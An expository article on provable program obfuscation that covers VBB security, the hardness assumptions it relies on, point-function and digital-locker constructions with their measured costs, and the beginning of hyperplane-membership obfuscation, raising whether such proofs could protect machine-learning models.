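# Provable obfuscation of point functions, hyperplanes and other restricted function classes, and whether it extends to machine-learning models

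## What it means to obfuscate a function provably

Program obfuscation is rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals as little as possible. Programmers do this informally by scrambling names, inserting dead code and tangling the order of the steps, but patient readers can often work out what the code does. Cryptographers look for obfuscators with a proof that the new code reveals nothing beyond what anyone could learn by running it. They have found such obfuscators for a few narrow kinds of program, most of which compare an input with a secret. A trained machine-learning model is also a program, and anyone who downloads one has all its weights (the numbers set by training). Whether the proofs could protect any part of a model depends on exactly what they prove.

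A password check is a simple example of a program that contains a secret. Suppose a company publishes its login script, so that anyone can read and run it. If the script stores the password in plain text, anyone who reads it learns the password. An ideal obfuscator would produce a script that still outputs 1 on the right password and 0 on everything else, but whose code reveals nothing more than someone could learn by typing guesses at a login screen. A reader could not extract the password's first letter, for example, or find out whether it contains a digit.

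### Code against queries

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues turned that last comparison into a definition, virtual black-box (VBB) security, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010; first version 2001). Canetti, Rothblum and Varia, in *Obfuscation of Hyperplane Membership*, explain it by comparing a real world with an imaginary one. In the real world, an attacker, which can be any efficient algorithm, receives the obfuscated code and may run it, take it apart or alter it. In the imaginary world, users get only an oracle, which takes an input and returns the program's output. If for every attacker there is an algorithm, called a simulator, that does as well using only the oracle, then the obfuscated code is no more useful to an attacker than the oracle.

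Written out, an obfuscator O for a class of programs has to meet three conditions:

1. Functionality: for every program C in the class, O(C) computes the same function as C.
2. Polynomial slowdown: O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C, and at most polynomially slower.
3. Virtual black box: for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every C in the class, the difference |Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C = 1]| is negligible.

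S^C is the simulator, which is given C's size and query access to C. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially in the program's size n, and a "negligible" quantity eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. Many constructions relax the functionality condition slightly to allow a negligible chance of a wrong output.

The slowdown condition rules out obfuscating a function by listing its output for every possible input. Such a table contains the function's complete input-output behavior and nothing else, so it would count as an obfuscation if the simulator had enough time to build it. For a 128-bit password, the table would have 2^128 rows.

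The order of the words in the third condition matters because it lets the simulator depend on the attacker. For example, an attacker might carry a list of the thousand most common passwords and try each one on the downloaded script. The matching simulator carries the same list and sends the same guesses to the box. Both succeed on the same passwords, so guessing never counts against an obfuscator. A trick that works on the code but has no equivalent at the login screen would count against it.

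The attacker and the simulator each output a single bit, a guess at some yes-or-no fact about C. Barak and colleagues also consider definitions in which the attacker may output anything, and find them hopeless because the attacker can output the obfuscated program itself. That program is a working copy of C, which a simulator limited to queries usually cannot produce. But the one-bit definition can allow leaks when programs accept many inputs. Assuming a secure obfuscator for programs that test whether a point lies on a secret hyperplane, Barak, Bitansky and colleagues argue in *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (2014) that an obfuscation of such programs can satisfy the definition and still let a reader find one of the accepted inputs. A password check does not have this problem because it accepts only one string, and each bit of that string is a yes-or-no fact.

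Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet the three conditions for all programs. They constructed programs that release a secret to anyone who can feed them a working copy of their own code, however scrambled. Block (2026), in *Lecture 19*, gives a version of the argument that fits on a few slides. Obfuscation therefore has to be proved possible for one class of programs at a time, and a lot depends on how much can be learned from queries alone.

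### From functions that queries expose to functions that queries never trigger

Consider a secret string s of n bits and the program that computes f(x) = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ modulo 2. This linear function counts the positions where s and x both have a 1, and outputs 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. Anyone who can run the program can recover s with n queries, because the program returns sᵢ on the input that has a 1 only in position i. If n = 4 and s = 1011, the program returns 1, 0, 1 and 1 on the inputs 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001.

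An obfuscator for this class can print s in plain text inside a fixed standard program and still satisfy the definition perfectly. The simulator makes its n queries, works out s, writes the same standard program, runs the attacker on it and outputs the attacker's answer. The two probabilities are exactly equal, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. Barak and colleagues state the general principle that any class an algorithm can learn exactly from queries is trivially obfuscatable, because the learning algorithm's output serves as the obfuscation.

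VBB security measures how much more an attacker can learn from a function's code than from querying it as a black box. If queries already reveal the whole function, the code adds nothing, and a correct proof of VBB security protects nothing. An owner who wants to keep a function secret therefore has to establish first that queries do not expose it. Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai note in *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* that these trivial cases include every single logic gate and also circuits with one layer of threshold gates (a threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cutoff), which is the form of a linear classifier.

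At the opposite end are classes where queries reveal almost nothing. Cryptographers call a class evasive if, for any input fixed in advance, a program drawn at random from the class outputs 0 on it except with negligible probability. Checks for a random 128-bit password form such a class. A user who makes 2^40 guesses, about a trillion, finds the password with probability at most 2^-88. Evasiveness is a property of the class and how programs are drawn from it, since each individual check does accept one string.

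For an evasive class, the simulator hardly needs black-box access to the program. Srinivasan and Liu (2025) point out in their lecture notes, *Compute-and-Compare Obfuscation*, that it can answer all its own queries with 0 and almost surely be right. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues describe a simulator that works for any evasive class whose programs are drawn at random. It draws an unrelated program from the class, obfuscates it, and runs the attacker on the result. If the attacker behaves the same way on this code as on the real code, it learns nothing from the real code about the particular program inside. They also prove that security in this setting is equivalent to a simpler condition, that no attacker can predict a yes-or-no fact true of half the class noticeably better than chance.

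If its security proof is right, almost nobody who runs an obfuscated evasive program will ever see it output 1. The program is useful only to the few who know the secret. *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) describes two groups of users. Those who can already predict the secret, such as the owner of a password, get a program that works, but the security guarantee does not cover them. Everyone else, including a stranger who has the code, is covered by the guarantee and only ever sees the program output 0.

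Barak, Bitansky and colleagues retell a less obvious example. A software publisher discovers that certain rare inputs make its product misbehave, and ships a patch that recognises and rejects them. If the patch is readable, an attacker can learn the dangerous inputs from it and use them on the many machines that have not yet installed it, which may take months. An obfuscated patch would still block dangerous inputs without teaching anybody how to make one. The one-bit definition is too weak here, because the publisher cares above all that nobody can find an input the patch recognises, and an attacker may be able to find one even where VBB security holds.

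Most of the known constructions belong to the evasive end, though some evasive classes have no VBB obfuscator either. Functions such as encryption algorithms lie in between, because their outputs vary but no one can reconstruct the functions from queries.

### How unpredictable the secret has to be

An evasive class needs a secret that is hard to guess, and the standard measure of this is min-entropy. A secret has k bits of min-entropy if the best single guess succeeds with probability 2^-k. A uniformly random 128-bit string has 128 bits of min-entropy, and a random four-digit PIN has about 13, since there are 10,000 possible PINs and 2^13 is 8,192.

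Min-entropy depends only on the probability of the most likely value, so it can be far lower than the average uncertainty. If a person picks "123456" half of the time and a random 128-bit string otherwise, the Shannon entropy, the usual average measure, is about 65 bits. The min-entropy is only about 1 bit, because the guess "123456" works half the time. Min-entropy is the measure that matters to an owner whose password is the likely one. Theorems on obfuscation often require "super-logarithmic" min-entropy because a secret of length n with only c·log₂ n bits of min-entropy, for a constant c, may be one of n^c equally likely values, and an efficient attacker can try all of them.

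The total number of combinations can also overstate security when a program checks a secret in pieces. Lynn and colleagues describe a document that opens after a sequence of five passwords, each of which the attacker has narrowed down to 10,000 candidates. That leaves 10^20 combinations, or about 66 bits, but if the program confirms each password separately, the attacker needs at most 50,000 tries. Obfuscation cannot fix this, because a sealed box computing the same function would also confirm the passwords one by one. Lynn and colleagues instead obfuscate a function that responds only to the whole sequence.

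As stated above, the third condition has to hold for every program in the class, including the one whose password is "123456". Canetti and colleagues call this a serious obstacle to positive results, because the usual cryptographic tools deal with randomly chosen instances. Many theorems therefore prove distributional VBB security instead, which requires the simulator's success to match the attacker's on average over programs drawn from a stated distribution. That distribution typically has to meet a min-entropy requirement. In the result of Wichs and Zirdelis, for example, the obfuscated program computes some function f and compares the result with a secret target, which must have enough min-entropy even to someone who knows f.

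In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai defend the weaker notion on the ground that in most proposed uses the program contains a cryptographic key, and keys are drawn at random. This is a good defence for keys but a poor one for passwords that people make up. Machine-learning models will need a further argument, because their weights come from training on data and follow no distribution that anyone can write down.

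Goldwasser and Kalai mainly address a different gap in the original definition in that 2005 paper. Real attackers usually know something already, such as a hint about the password or a scrambled copy of the same password from another website. Any such side information about the hidden program or its surroundings is called auxiliary input. To account for it, their definition gives the same extra string z to the attacker and the simulator, and the simulator must still match what the attacker learns.

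Auxiliary input can be dependent on the obfuscated program or independent of it. Suppose Alice wants her assistant Bob to read only her mail about travel, and gives him an obfuscated program that decrypts a message and shows it if the subject line begins with the word "travel". A month later she gives him a second program for mail about recruiting. Both programs contain the same decryption key, so each is auxiliary input that depends on the secret in the other. Now suppose Bob works for both Alice and Carol, who have unrelated signing keys, and each gives him a restricted signing program. Carol's program is independent auxiliary input with respect to Alice's. Formally, auxiliary input z is independent if it is fixed before the program is drawn.

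Goldwasser and Kalai argue that a positive result is of little use unless it still holds when the attacker has auxiliary input, and they show that many natural classes fail this test. The requirement is reasonable, but it cannot be met for every auxiliary input z, since z might be the password. Positive theorems therefore require the secret to have enough entropy given what the attacker already knows. The guarantee of Wichs and Zirdelis, for example, holds as long as the target remains sufficiently unpredictable to someone who has both f and z.

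### What the proofs assume

The proof for linear functions needed no assumption, but a proof for any class with a secret that queries cannot feasibly reveal does. Suppose an attacker has the obfuscated check for a random password and wants to decide whether the program accepts some string that begins with 1. If it does, the string itself is proof, so the question belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P equalled NP, every such problem would also be easy to solve, and the attacker could recover the password bit by bit by testing longer and longer prefixes. A simulator that can only query the function could not do this. An unconditional proof that password checks can be obfuscated would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP, which is a famous open problem. For these classes, "provable" means provable under an assumption, and some of the assumptions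 are much better trusted than others.

The decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption (DDH) concerns a group, a set with a multiplication, in which every element is a power of one element g. Someone picks secret random exponents a and b and publishes g, g^a and g^b. Under DDH, no efficient algorithm can then tell g^ab from a random element of the group. Boneh (1998), in *The decision Diffie-Hellman problem*, called DDH "a gold mine" because people can build many cryptographic systems on it.

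Whether DDH is plausible depends on the group, as a note by Trevisan (2009) illustrates. It is false in the group of all non-zero numbers modulo a prime p, because we can quickly test whether a number is a square modulo p. A random element is a square half of the time, while g^ab is a square whenever a or b is even, which happens three quarters of the time, so the test helps distinguish them. If p has the form 2p′ + 1 with p′ also prime, and g generates only the squares, then every element is a square, so the test no longer helps and DDH is plausible.

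Learning with errors (LWE) concerns linear equations modulo a number q in a secret vector s of n numbers. Each equation consists of a random public vector a and the value ⟨a, s⟩ + e modulo q, where ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and e is a small random error. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would recover s from about n equations. With them, the elimination steps combine the errors until they hide the answer. The LWE assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the pairs (a, ⟨a, s⟩ + e) from random ones. A large quantum computer could break DDH with Shor's algorithm, but nobody knows an efficient quantum attack on LWE.

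The random oracle model is a setting for proofs that idealises the hash function, the public scrambling routine that turns any string into a short fingerprint. In the model everyone, including the attacker, can look up values of one truly random function R, but there is no code for R to study. Lynn and colleagues observe that, in this model, the old practice of storing a scrambled password gives a provable obfuscation of the password check. The program stores R(password) and compares it with R(x) for each input x. A real hash function, however, is a short program that anybody can read. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed protocols that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every actual function in its place. Barak and colleagues describe these protocols as contrived. A random-oracle proof is still good evidence, because it shows that an attack would have to exploit something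 particular about the hash function in use.

The generic group model restricts the attacker to multiplying group elements and comparing them for equality. Attackers on real groups can do more. For example, the elements of Trevisan's group are whole numbers, and the fastest known attacks on groups of that kind use the prime factors of these numbers. Canetti and colleagues use the model because their obfuscator needs a new assumption, considerably stronger than DDH. They prove that the assumption holds against generic attackers and offer this as evidence that it is feasible. But Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, writing about obfuscators whose security proofs treat group operations as calls to an oracle, stress that as far as they know such proofs have no immediate bearing on security outside the model.

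LWE and DDH are the most standard of these assumptions. Many researchers have attacked them for decades, and much other cryptography would break if they were false. The random oracle model comes next, since systems in daily use depend on it and its known failures are artificial. A proof in the generic group model alone gives the weakest support. The many stronger versions of DDH and LWE devised for particular proofs are harder to rank. One example is the version of DDH in which one exponent has only super-logarithmic min-entropy. Cryptographers disagree about whether a proof from such an assumption gives stronger support than a proof with a random oracle. Wichs and Zirdelis wrote in 2017 that obfuscators for point functions (password checks) had relied on random oracles or on assumptions they call "(semi-)standard", those for hyperplanes on a strong form of DDH, and the latest ones for conjunctions,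 which test selected bits of the input, on a non-standard variant of LWE. They write that before their paper, no expressive class of programs had a meaningful obfuscator under a standard assumption.

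## Point functions

A point function outputs 1 on a single secret input x and 0 on every other input. The password check from the previous section is an example. Most early successes in provable obfuscation concern this class. In 2010, Bitansky and Canetti wrote in *On Strong Simulation and Composable Point Obfuscation* that cryptographers knew how to build VBB obfuscators essentially only for point functions and their extensions.

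An obfuscator for a point function replaces the secret input x with a value that lets a user check a guess but gives no other help in finding x. Constructions differ in the assumptions they need and in whether they protect every x or only an x drawn from a distribution with enough min-entropy.

### Storing a hash

The simplest method is the stored hash from the previous section, where the program stores R(x) and accepts y if R(y) = R(x). In the version that Lynn and colleagues proved secure in the random oracle model, R outputs 2k bits if x has k bits. The program makes a mistake only if at least one of the 2^k − 1 wrong inputs has the same hash as x, which happens with probability below 2^-k.

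The simulator has to reproduce the attacker's behavior without being given x. It draws a random string ρ of 2k bits and gives the attacker a program that stores ρ. It also answers the attacker's queries to R. When the attacker queries R(z), the simulator first runs the black box on z. If the box outputs 0, the simulator replies with a fresh random string. If the box outputs 1, then z = x, and the simulator replies with ρ. What the attacker sees has exactly the same distribution as with the real program, so the simulation is perfect for every x, including easily guessed values such as "123456".

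The simulator can also reproduce the output of attackers that return long strings instead of one bit, but only because it chooses the values of R itself. *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) proves that when the simulator cannot do this, a class of functions can be obfuscated against such attackers only if the functions can be learned exactly from queries. Point functions cannot be, so any obfuscator for them that uses an actual function in place of R can meet at most the one-bit definition.

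### The pair (r, r^x)

In *Towards Realizing Random Oracles* (1997), Canetti looked for actual functions that hide all partial information about their input, as a random oracle does. His construction uses a group of prime order q, and the secret x is a number between 1 and q − 1.

1. Pick a random group element r other than 1.
2. Compute r^x and output the pair (r, r^x).
3. To test a guess y, compute r^y and accept if it equals r^x.

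The powers r^1, r^2, …, r^(q−1) are all different because q is prime, so the program never accepts a wrong guess.

The squares modulo 23 form a small group of this kind, with the 11 elements 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18. If r = 2 and the secret is x = 7, the obfuscator publishes (2, 13), because 2^7 = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13. When a user tries 5, the program computes 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23, and rejects. When a user tries 7, the program gets 13 and accepts. An attacker who lists the powers of 2 gets 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, and finds the secret at the seventh step.

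In a group of realistic size, nobody could list all the powers of r. *Practical Implementations of Program Obfuscators for Point Functions* (Di Crescenzo, Bahler and colleagues, 2016) uses a prime modulus of about 2,050 bits, so the full list would have more than 2^2000 entries. Testing a guess y takes only a few thousand multiplications, because repeated squaring computes r^y. The prime has to be so long because known methods for recovering an exponent are much faster than listing the powers. But the size of the group protects x only if x is itself hard to guess. If x encodes a four-digit PIN, the attacker needs at most 10,000 tries in any group.

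If x is uniformly random, ordinary DDH is enough to prove security. Canetti used a stronger assumption to cover non-uniform x as well. As Wee states it in the January 2005 version of his paper, no efficient algorithm can tell (g^a, g^b, g^ab) from (g^a, g^b, g^c) when a is drawn from any distribution whose min-entropy is super-logarithmic in the bit length of q, and b and c are drawn uniformly. In the obfuscator, a is the secret x and g^b is the base r, so the published pair is (g^b, g^ab). Under the assumption, this pair looks like two unrelated random elements.

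An argument of Canetti's extends this from randomly drawn secrets to every x. For a given attacker and a tolerance ε, say 1%, let L be the list of all secrets on which the attacker's chance of outputting 1 differs by more than ε from its chance on a program with a random secret. If L were longer than any polynomial, we could take the larger group of entries whose differences have the same sign. A secret drawn uniformly from that group would have super-logarithmic min-entropy, and the attacker could distinguish its program from one with a random secret, contradicting the assumption. So L is short enough for a simulator to store. The simulator tries every entry of L on the black box. If the box accepts one, the simulator uses it as x to build a genuine obfuscated program and runs the attacker on that. Otherwise, it runs the attacker on a program with a random secret, which changes the attacker's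 chance of outputting 1 by at most ε.

So the attacker can do little more than check a list of guesses. The theorem is slightly weaker than the VBB definition in the previous section, which requires a single simulator with negligible error, whereas here the simulator may grow as ε shrinks. The list L also depends on the attacker, and although the proof shows that L exists, nobody knows how to compute it. Wee does not consider this a major shortcoming and describes the simulator as getting "a small amount of help".

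### A very strongly one-way permutation

Wee's own scheme replaces the group with a one-way permutation, a function π that rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but hard to invert. Storing π(x) alone would not be safe, since a function can be hard to invert and still reveal the first bit of its input. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking string, also fails, because it hides its seed only when the seed is uniformly random. A commitment scheme, which fixes a value while keeping it secret, hides too much. Nobody should be able to tell a commitment to 000…0 from a commitment to 111…1, but an obfuscated password check has to let anyone who guesses 000…0 find out whether it is right.

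Wee's obfuscator applies π many times and takes one scrambled bit from each stage:

1. Draw 3n random strings τ₁, …, τ₃ₙ of n bits each.
2. Compute the chain x, π(x), π(π(x)) and so on, up to 3n values.
3. For each i, compute the inner product modulo 2 of the i-th value in the chain with τᵢ, which is a single bit.
4. Output all the strings τᵢ and the 3n bits.

To test a guess y, the program repeats the computation with y and compares the bits. A wrong guess matches each bit with probability one half, so it matches them all with probability 2^-3n. Summed over all pairs of different n-bit strings, the chance of a mistake is at most 2^-n. For a 128-bit secret, the program stores 49,536 bits, about 6 kilobytes. Wee also gives a version that reuses randomness and stores a number of bits proportional to n.

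Wee assumes that there is a constant c such that every attacker of polynomial size s recovers x from π(x) with probability at most s^c / 2^n, for a random x. An efficient attacker can therefore invert π on only polynomially many of the 2^n possible inputs. The security proof again uses the list L. If an attacker could distinguish the published bits from random ones for many secrets, it could predict one of the bits from the others. A technique of Goldreich and Levin turns such a predictor into an algorithm that recovers the whole string. This algorithm would invert π on at least ε|L|/16n inputs, so L must be short. Like Canetti's theorem, this one holds for every x, with a simulator that depends on ε.

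This assumption is far stronger than ordinary one-wayness. Cryptographers often measure an attack by its running time divided by its success probability. Ordinary one-way functions require that ratio to be larger than any polynomial, while Wee needs it to be nearly 2^n, which is what plain guessing achieves against any function. Wee writes that he is not arguing that the assumption is reasonable, but he proves that a truly random permutation satisfies it with overwhelming probability. The assumption therefore identifies one specific way in which π must behave like a random oracle.

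An assumption of about this strength is also necessary for an obfuscator that protects every x, by an argument Wee credits to Trevisan. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether a circuit accepts at least one input noticeably faster than by trying all inputs. If all but the first ℓ bits of x are 0, where ℓ is slightly more than logarithmic in n, there are too many possible secrets for an efficient simulator to guess, but few enough for the fast algorithm to search. An attacker could fix the zeros in the obfuscated code and use the algorithm to decide whether the code accepts any string that begins with 1. This reveals the first bit of x, which the simulator cannot reliably find. So an obfuscator for every x can exist only if no algorithm beats exhaustive search by this much.

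Much weaker assumptions suffice when the secret x has high min-entropy. Wee notes that if x has at least n^δ bits of min-entropy for some constant δ > 0, earlier constructions need only collision-resistant hash functions, for which it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. The obfuscated program in these constructions may be wrong on some inputs, but no efficient algorithm can find one.

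### Releasing a message, and using several obfuscations together

Many applications need a program that returns a message rather than just 1. Canetti and Dakdouk (2008), in *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, study programs that return a hidden message m on the secret input x and nothing on any other input. They call such a program a digital locker. It can serve as an encryption scheme with x as the key. Ordinary encryption assumes a uniformly random key, but a digital locker should keep m as safe as the password x, even if x is weak.

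A locker, which hides a message under a key x, can be built from ordinary point-function obfuscations. To hide a message of m bits, the owner picks a random decoy s different from x and publishes m + 1 obfuscated point functions. The first contains x. Each of the others encodes one bit of the message, containing x if the bit is 1 and s if it is 0. A user who knows x checks it on the first program, then runs the others on x and reads each output as one bit of the message.

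The group of squares modulo 23 again gives a small example. Let x = 7, s = 4 and the message be 101. With the bases 2, 3, 4 and 9, the owner publishes (2, 13), (3, 2), (4, 3) and (9, 4), where the third pair contains the decoy. A user who enters 7 finds that 2^7 is 13, so the locker opens. Next, 3^7 is 2, which matches and gives a 1. The third pair gives a 0 because 4^7 is 8, not 3. Finally, 9^7 is 4, which matches and gives a 1, so the message is 101.

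Here it is not enough for each obfuscation to be secure on its own. If an attacker could tell which programs contain the same secret, it could read the message without learning x. Plain hashes would fail because the owner would publish R(x), R(x), R(s) and R(x), and the repetitions would reveal the bits 101. Lynn and colleagues had used the same weakness to show that an obfuscator can be secure for one program and insecure for two. Their remedy is a salt, a new random string ψ that the obfuscator draws for each program, publishes, and hashes together with the secret. They also give a much more efficient locker, which hashes ψ and x together, stores the first part of the result as the check value, and uses the rest as a one-time mask for the message.

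Salted lockers remain secure when used together, so they can serve as parts of larger programs. Lynn and colleagues describe an organization whose secrets are the nodes of a graph, with a password on every edge. Users begin at a start node and can follow an edge if they know its password. The owner gives each node a random key and needs only one locker per edge, even though there may be exponentially many valid routes. Each locker opens only for someone who supplies both the key of the node at the start of the edge and the right password, and it releases the secret and key of the next node. A user learns nothing about the parts of the graph that her passwords do not reach.

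No general rule lets programmers combine obfuscated parts in this way. Every program consists of logic gates, and each gate is trivial to obfuscate on its own, so such a rule would yield an obfuscator for all programs, which Barak and colleagues ruled out.

Composition is harder to prove without random oracles. Canetti's pairs at least conceal whether two programs contain the same random x, since DDH makes the quadruple (r, r^x, s, s^x) look random. But a locker for a long message needs many programs, and their secrets may be related in other ways. Bitansky and Canetti explain why the list argument then fails. An attacker given one program has a single list of guesses, but an attacker given many may find one secret, use it to choose its next guesses, and so on. With t programs, the number of guesses it might make grows like n^t, which is more than an efficient simulator can store unless t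 is constant.

They resolve this by changing the definition to virtual grey-box (VGB) security, which allows the simulator unlimited computing time but still only a polynomial number of queries to the black box. The simulator can therefore compute the attacker's next list of guesses whenever it needs one. It tries the first list, computes a new list from any secrets it finds, and repeats this at most t times. It then runs the attacker on genuine obfuscations of the secrets it found and random obfuscations of the rest.

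Unlimited computing time makes little difference for point functions, because a few thousand wrong guesses at a random 128-bit string reveal almost nothing about it. But a few outputs of an encryption program might determine its key, which a simulator with unlimited computing time could then compute. VGB security would allow the obfuscated code to reveal that key, so Bitansky and Canetti recommend the notion mainly for functions that remain unknown after polynomially many queries, even with unlimited computing time.

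Under this definition, Bitansky and Canetti prove that Canetti's (r, r^x) scheme is safe for any polynomial number of programs with arbitrarily related secrets, as long as each secret alone has super-logarithmic min-entropy. A single locker built from these obfuscations satisfies full VBB security. Earlier proofs covered only messages that were independent of the key, but this one also covers a file that contains the locker's own password. The proof needs a version of Canetti's assumption for many secrets at once. They show that this version holds in the generic group model, but they do not know whether it follows from the version for one secret.

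### More standard assumptions

In *Point-Function Obfuscation* (2016), Bellare and Stepanovs surveyed the subject, found fewer constructions than definitions, and criticized the assumptions behind some of the constructions. They remarked that it is "a bit of a stretch" to call the (r, r^x) scheme a construction in its version for attackers with auxiliary input, since the assumption more or less states that the scheme is secure. They also pointed out that this assumption is false if VGB obfuscation is possible for all programs, which Bitansky and Canetti had left open for circuits. They objected that Wee's scheme relies on a novel assumption about a single fixed permutation, and noted that Goldwasser and Kalai had shown the scheme to be insecure against attackers with auxiliary input.

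These criticisms are fair, though the first is less damaging than it sounds. An assumption that restates a scheme's security can still be true, and (r, r^x) is simple enough for many people to try to break. The more serious problem is that a proof from such an assumption gives no reason to trust the scheme beyond the fact that those attempts have failed.

Bellare and Stepanovs build alternatives from better-studied tools. One uses deterministic public-key encryption, in which the same message under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. The owner generates a key pair, encrypts x, throws the decryption key away and publishes the encryption key with the ciphertext. A user tests a guess by encrypting it and comparing the ciphertexts. With known encryption schemes, this gives security under LWE and several other standard assumptions, even against attackers with auxiliary input, provided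 that x is sub-exponentially hard to predict from that information. Another uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which guarantees only that obfuscations of two equally long programs with the same behavior look alike. Using iO to obfuscate a program that stores f(x), for a suitable one-way function f, gives a point-function obfuscator that works for the same kinds of secret that f can hide.

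LWE also gives a more direct construction. The owner publishes a random matrix A together with b = Ax + e, where e is a vector of small errors. To test y, the program computes b − Ay and accepts if every entry is small, which holds for y = x and almost certainly fails for any other y. The usual LWE assumption is for a uniformly random x, but Bitansky and Canetti cite a theorem that, for suitable parameters, it implies LWE with a low-entropy secret. The resulting obfuscators are secure if x has poly-logarithmic min-entropy, meaning some fixed power of log n. This is a little more than the super-logarithmic amount that suffices under Canetti's strong assumption, but the scheme needs only standard LWE.

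*The Magic of ELFs* (Zhandry, 2016) obfuscates point functions using extremely lossy functions (ELFs). An ELF comes in two versions, one that gives every input its own output and one that has only polynomially many outputs. An efficient attacker cannot tell them apart if the second version has enough outputs relative to the attacker's running time. The obfuscator uses the first version so that the program works correctly. The security proof switches to the second, in which the stored value can carry only a logarithmic number of bits about x, too few to make an unpredictable x predictable. The obfuscator remains secure against attackers with auxiliary input. Zhandry constructs the ELFs by assuming that breaking DDH takes exponential time, which is plausible for elliptic-curve groups. This assumption is stronger than ordinary DDH, but the problem is familiar, and people have looked for faster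 attacks on those groups for decades.

Recent work has mostly linked point functions to other parts of cryptography. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) obtains a point-function obfuscator secure against quantum attackers as a corollary of subspace-hiding obfuscation, a method for hiding which linear subspace a program tests for. Point-function obfuscation on ordinary computers implies one-way functions, because anyone who could work backwards from the obfuscated code could recover x. In *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (2026), Barhoush and Behera study obfuscators that can run on a quantum computer. They describe a setting where everyone has access to a hypothetical quantum device, and where point-function obfuscation exists but one-way functions do not, even ones that need a quantum computer to evaluate. So no generic method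 turns a quantum point-function obfuscator into a one-way function. The result has no direct practical use, but it suggests that obfuscating point functions may require weaker assumptions than cryptographers thought.

### Measured costs

Di Crescenzo and colleagues implemented five kinds of point-function obfuscator. They timed the first four on one core of a 2 GHz Intel Xeon server and the fifth on two machines with comparable processors. The table shows the stored data and the time to check one input.

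| Scheme and parameters | Assumption | Stored data | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted SHA-512 hash, 512-bit salt, 2,048-bit input | random oracle | 128 bytes | 0.0002 s |
| (r, r^x), 2,048-bit exponents | DDH | under 1 MB | 0.0139 s |
| Deterministic encryption | decisional residuosity (a relative of factoring) | under 2.4 MB | 0.1005 s |
| Wee's scheme with modular exponentiation as π, n = 2,048 | discrete logarithms | 4,160 bytes, or 220 MB | 110.7 s, or 12.1 s |
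| Rounded matrix product, matrix of 285,707 × 1,336 numbers | learning with rounding (a relative of LWE) | 3.05 GB, or 68 bytes | 2.5 s, or 7.6 s |

Most of the stored data for the group-based schemes consists of precomputed powers that speed up exponentiation. The short version in the last row stores a seed and regenerates the matrix for every check. Its proof also assumes that knowing the seed does not help the attacker.

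The security proofs for the fast schemes cover fewer secrets. The (r, r^x) scheme takes about 70 times as long as a hash, which a user still wouldn't notice, but Di Crescenzo and colleagues claim security only for nearly uniform secrets, because they assume ordinary DDH. The scheme based on decisional residuosity requires the secret's min-entropy to exceed the length of the modulus by 256 bits. With a 2,048-bit modulus, that is 2,304 bits, far more than any human password has.

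Wee's scheme is the only one described as meeting a form of the VBB definition without a random oracle. It is slow because it performs 6,144 exponentiations in sequence, each producing one bit. Its guarantee for every x also requires more than the ordinary discrete-logarithm assumption, which says that an efficient attacker recovers a random exponent with negligible probability. Wee's theorem needs that probability to be below the much smaller bound s^c / 2^n.

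### What guessing still achieves

VBB security does not count guessing as a failure of the obfuscator. The black box in the definition allows more guesses than a login screen, which can lock an account after five failures. A downloaded program cannot enforce such a limit, because the attacker can always go back to a fresh copy. The secret's safety therefore depends on how many plausible values it has and how much computation each check takes.

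Even a secure obfuscator does not protect a password that an attacker can guess. Suppose a user picks a password from a public list of the million most common ones, which gives it at most 20 bits of min-entropy. At the speeds that Di Crescenzo and colleagues measured, one machine could try the whole list against the hash in 200 seconds and against the (r, r^x) scheme in under four hours. Trying it against Wee's scheme would take one machine 140 days, or a thousand machines about three and a half hours.

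Now suppose the user rolls dice to choose six words from a list of 7,776. There are 7,776^6 such passphrases, about 2.2 × 10^23, or roughly 77 bits of entropy. An attacker who can test a trillion guesses per second would run through the million common passwords in a microsecond, but would need about 7,000 years to try every passphrase. The dice are essential because six words from a well-known song may be near the top of an attacker's list.

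Owners of weaker secrets can make each check slow, as many password systems do. If a hash takes a microsecond, repeating it a million times makes an honest user wait one second and adds about 20 bits to the attacker's work. A single processor would then need about twelve days to try the million common passwords. The VBB definition doesn't capture this slowdown because it treats all polynomial running times alike.

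## Hyperplane membership

A hyperplane test does arithmetic on its input before deciding whether to accept it, while a point function only compares its input with a secret value. The test's secret is a vector a = (a₁, …, a_d) of d numbers modulo a prime p, and it accepts an input vector x if the inner product ⟨a, x⟩ = a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d is 0 modulo p. The accepted vectors form a hyperplane, the counterpart in d-dimensional space of a plane through the origin. Canetti and colleagues published an obfuscator for these tests in 2010.

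Of the p^d possible inputs, p^(d−1) pass, or one in p, so with a 256-bit prime a random guess almost never passes. The zero vector passes for every a, so testing it reveals nothing about a. The test checks only whether the inner product is exactly zero modulo p. It doesn't measure how close the inner product is to zero or whether it is positive or negative, so it can't determine which side of a hyperplane an input is on, as a linear classifier does.

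### The scheme

The obfuscator uses a group with p elements, of the same kind as in Canetti's point-function scheme.

1. Pick a random group element g other than 1.
2. Publish g^a₁, g^a₂, …, g^a_d.
3. To test x, raise the i-th published element to the power xᵢ, multiply the d results, and accept if the product is 1.

The product equals g^⟨a, x⟩, which is 1 exactly when p divides ⟨a, x⟩, so the program never gives a wrong answer.

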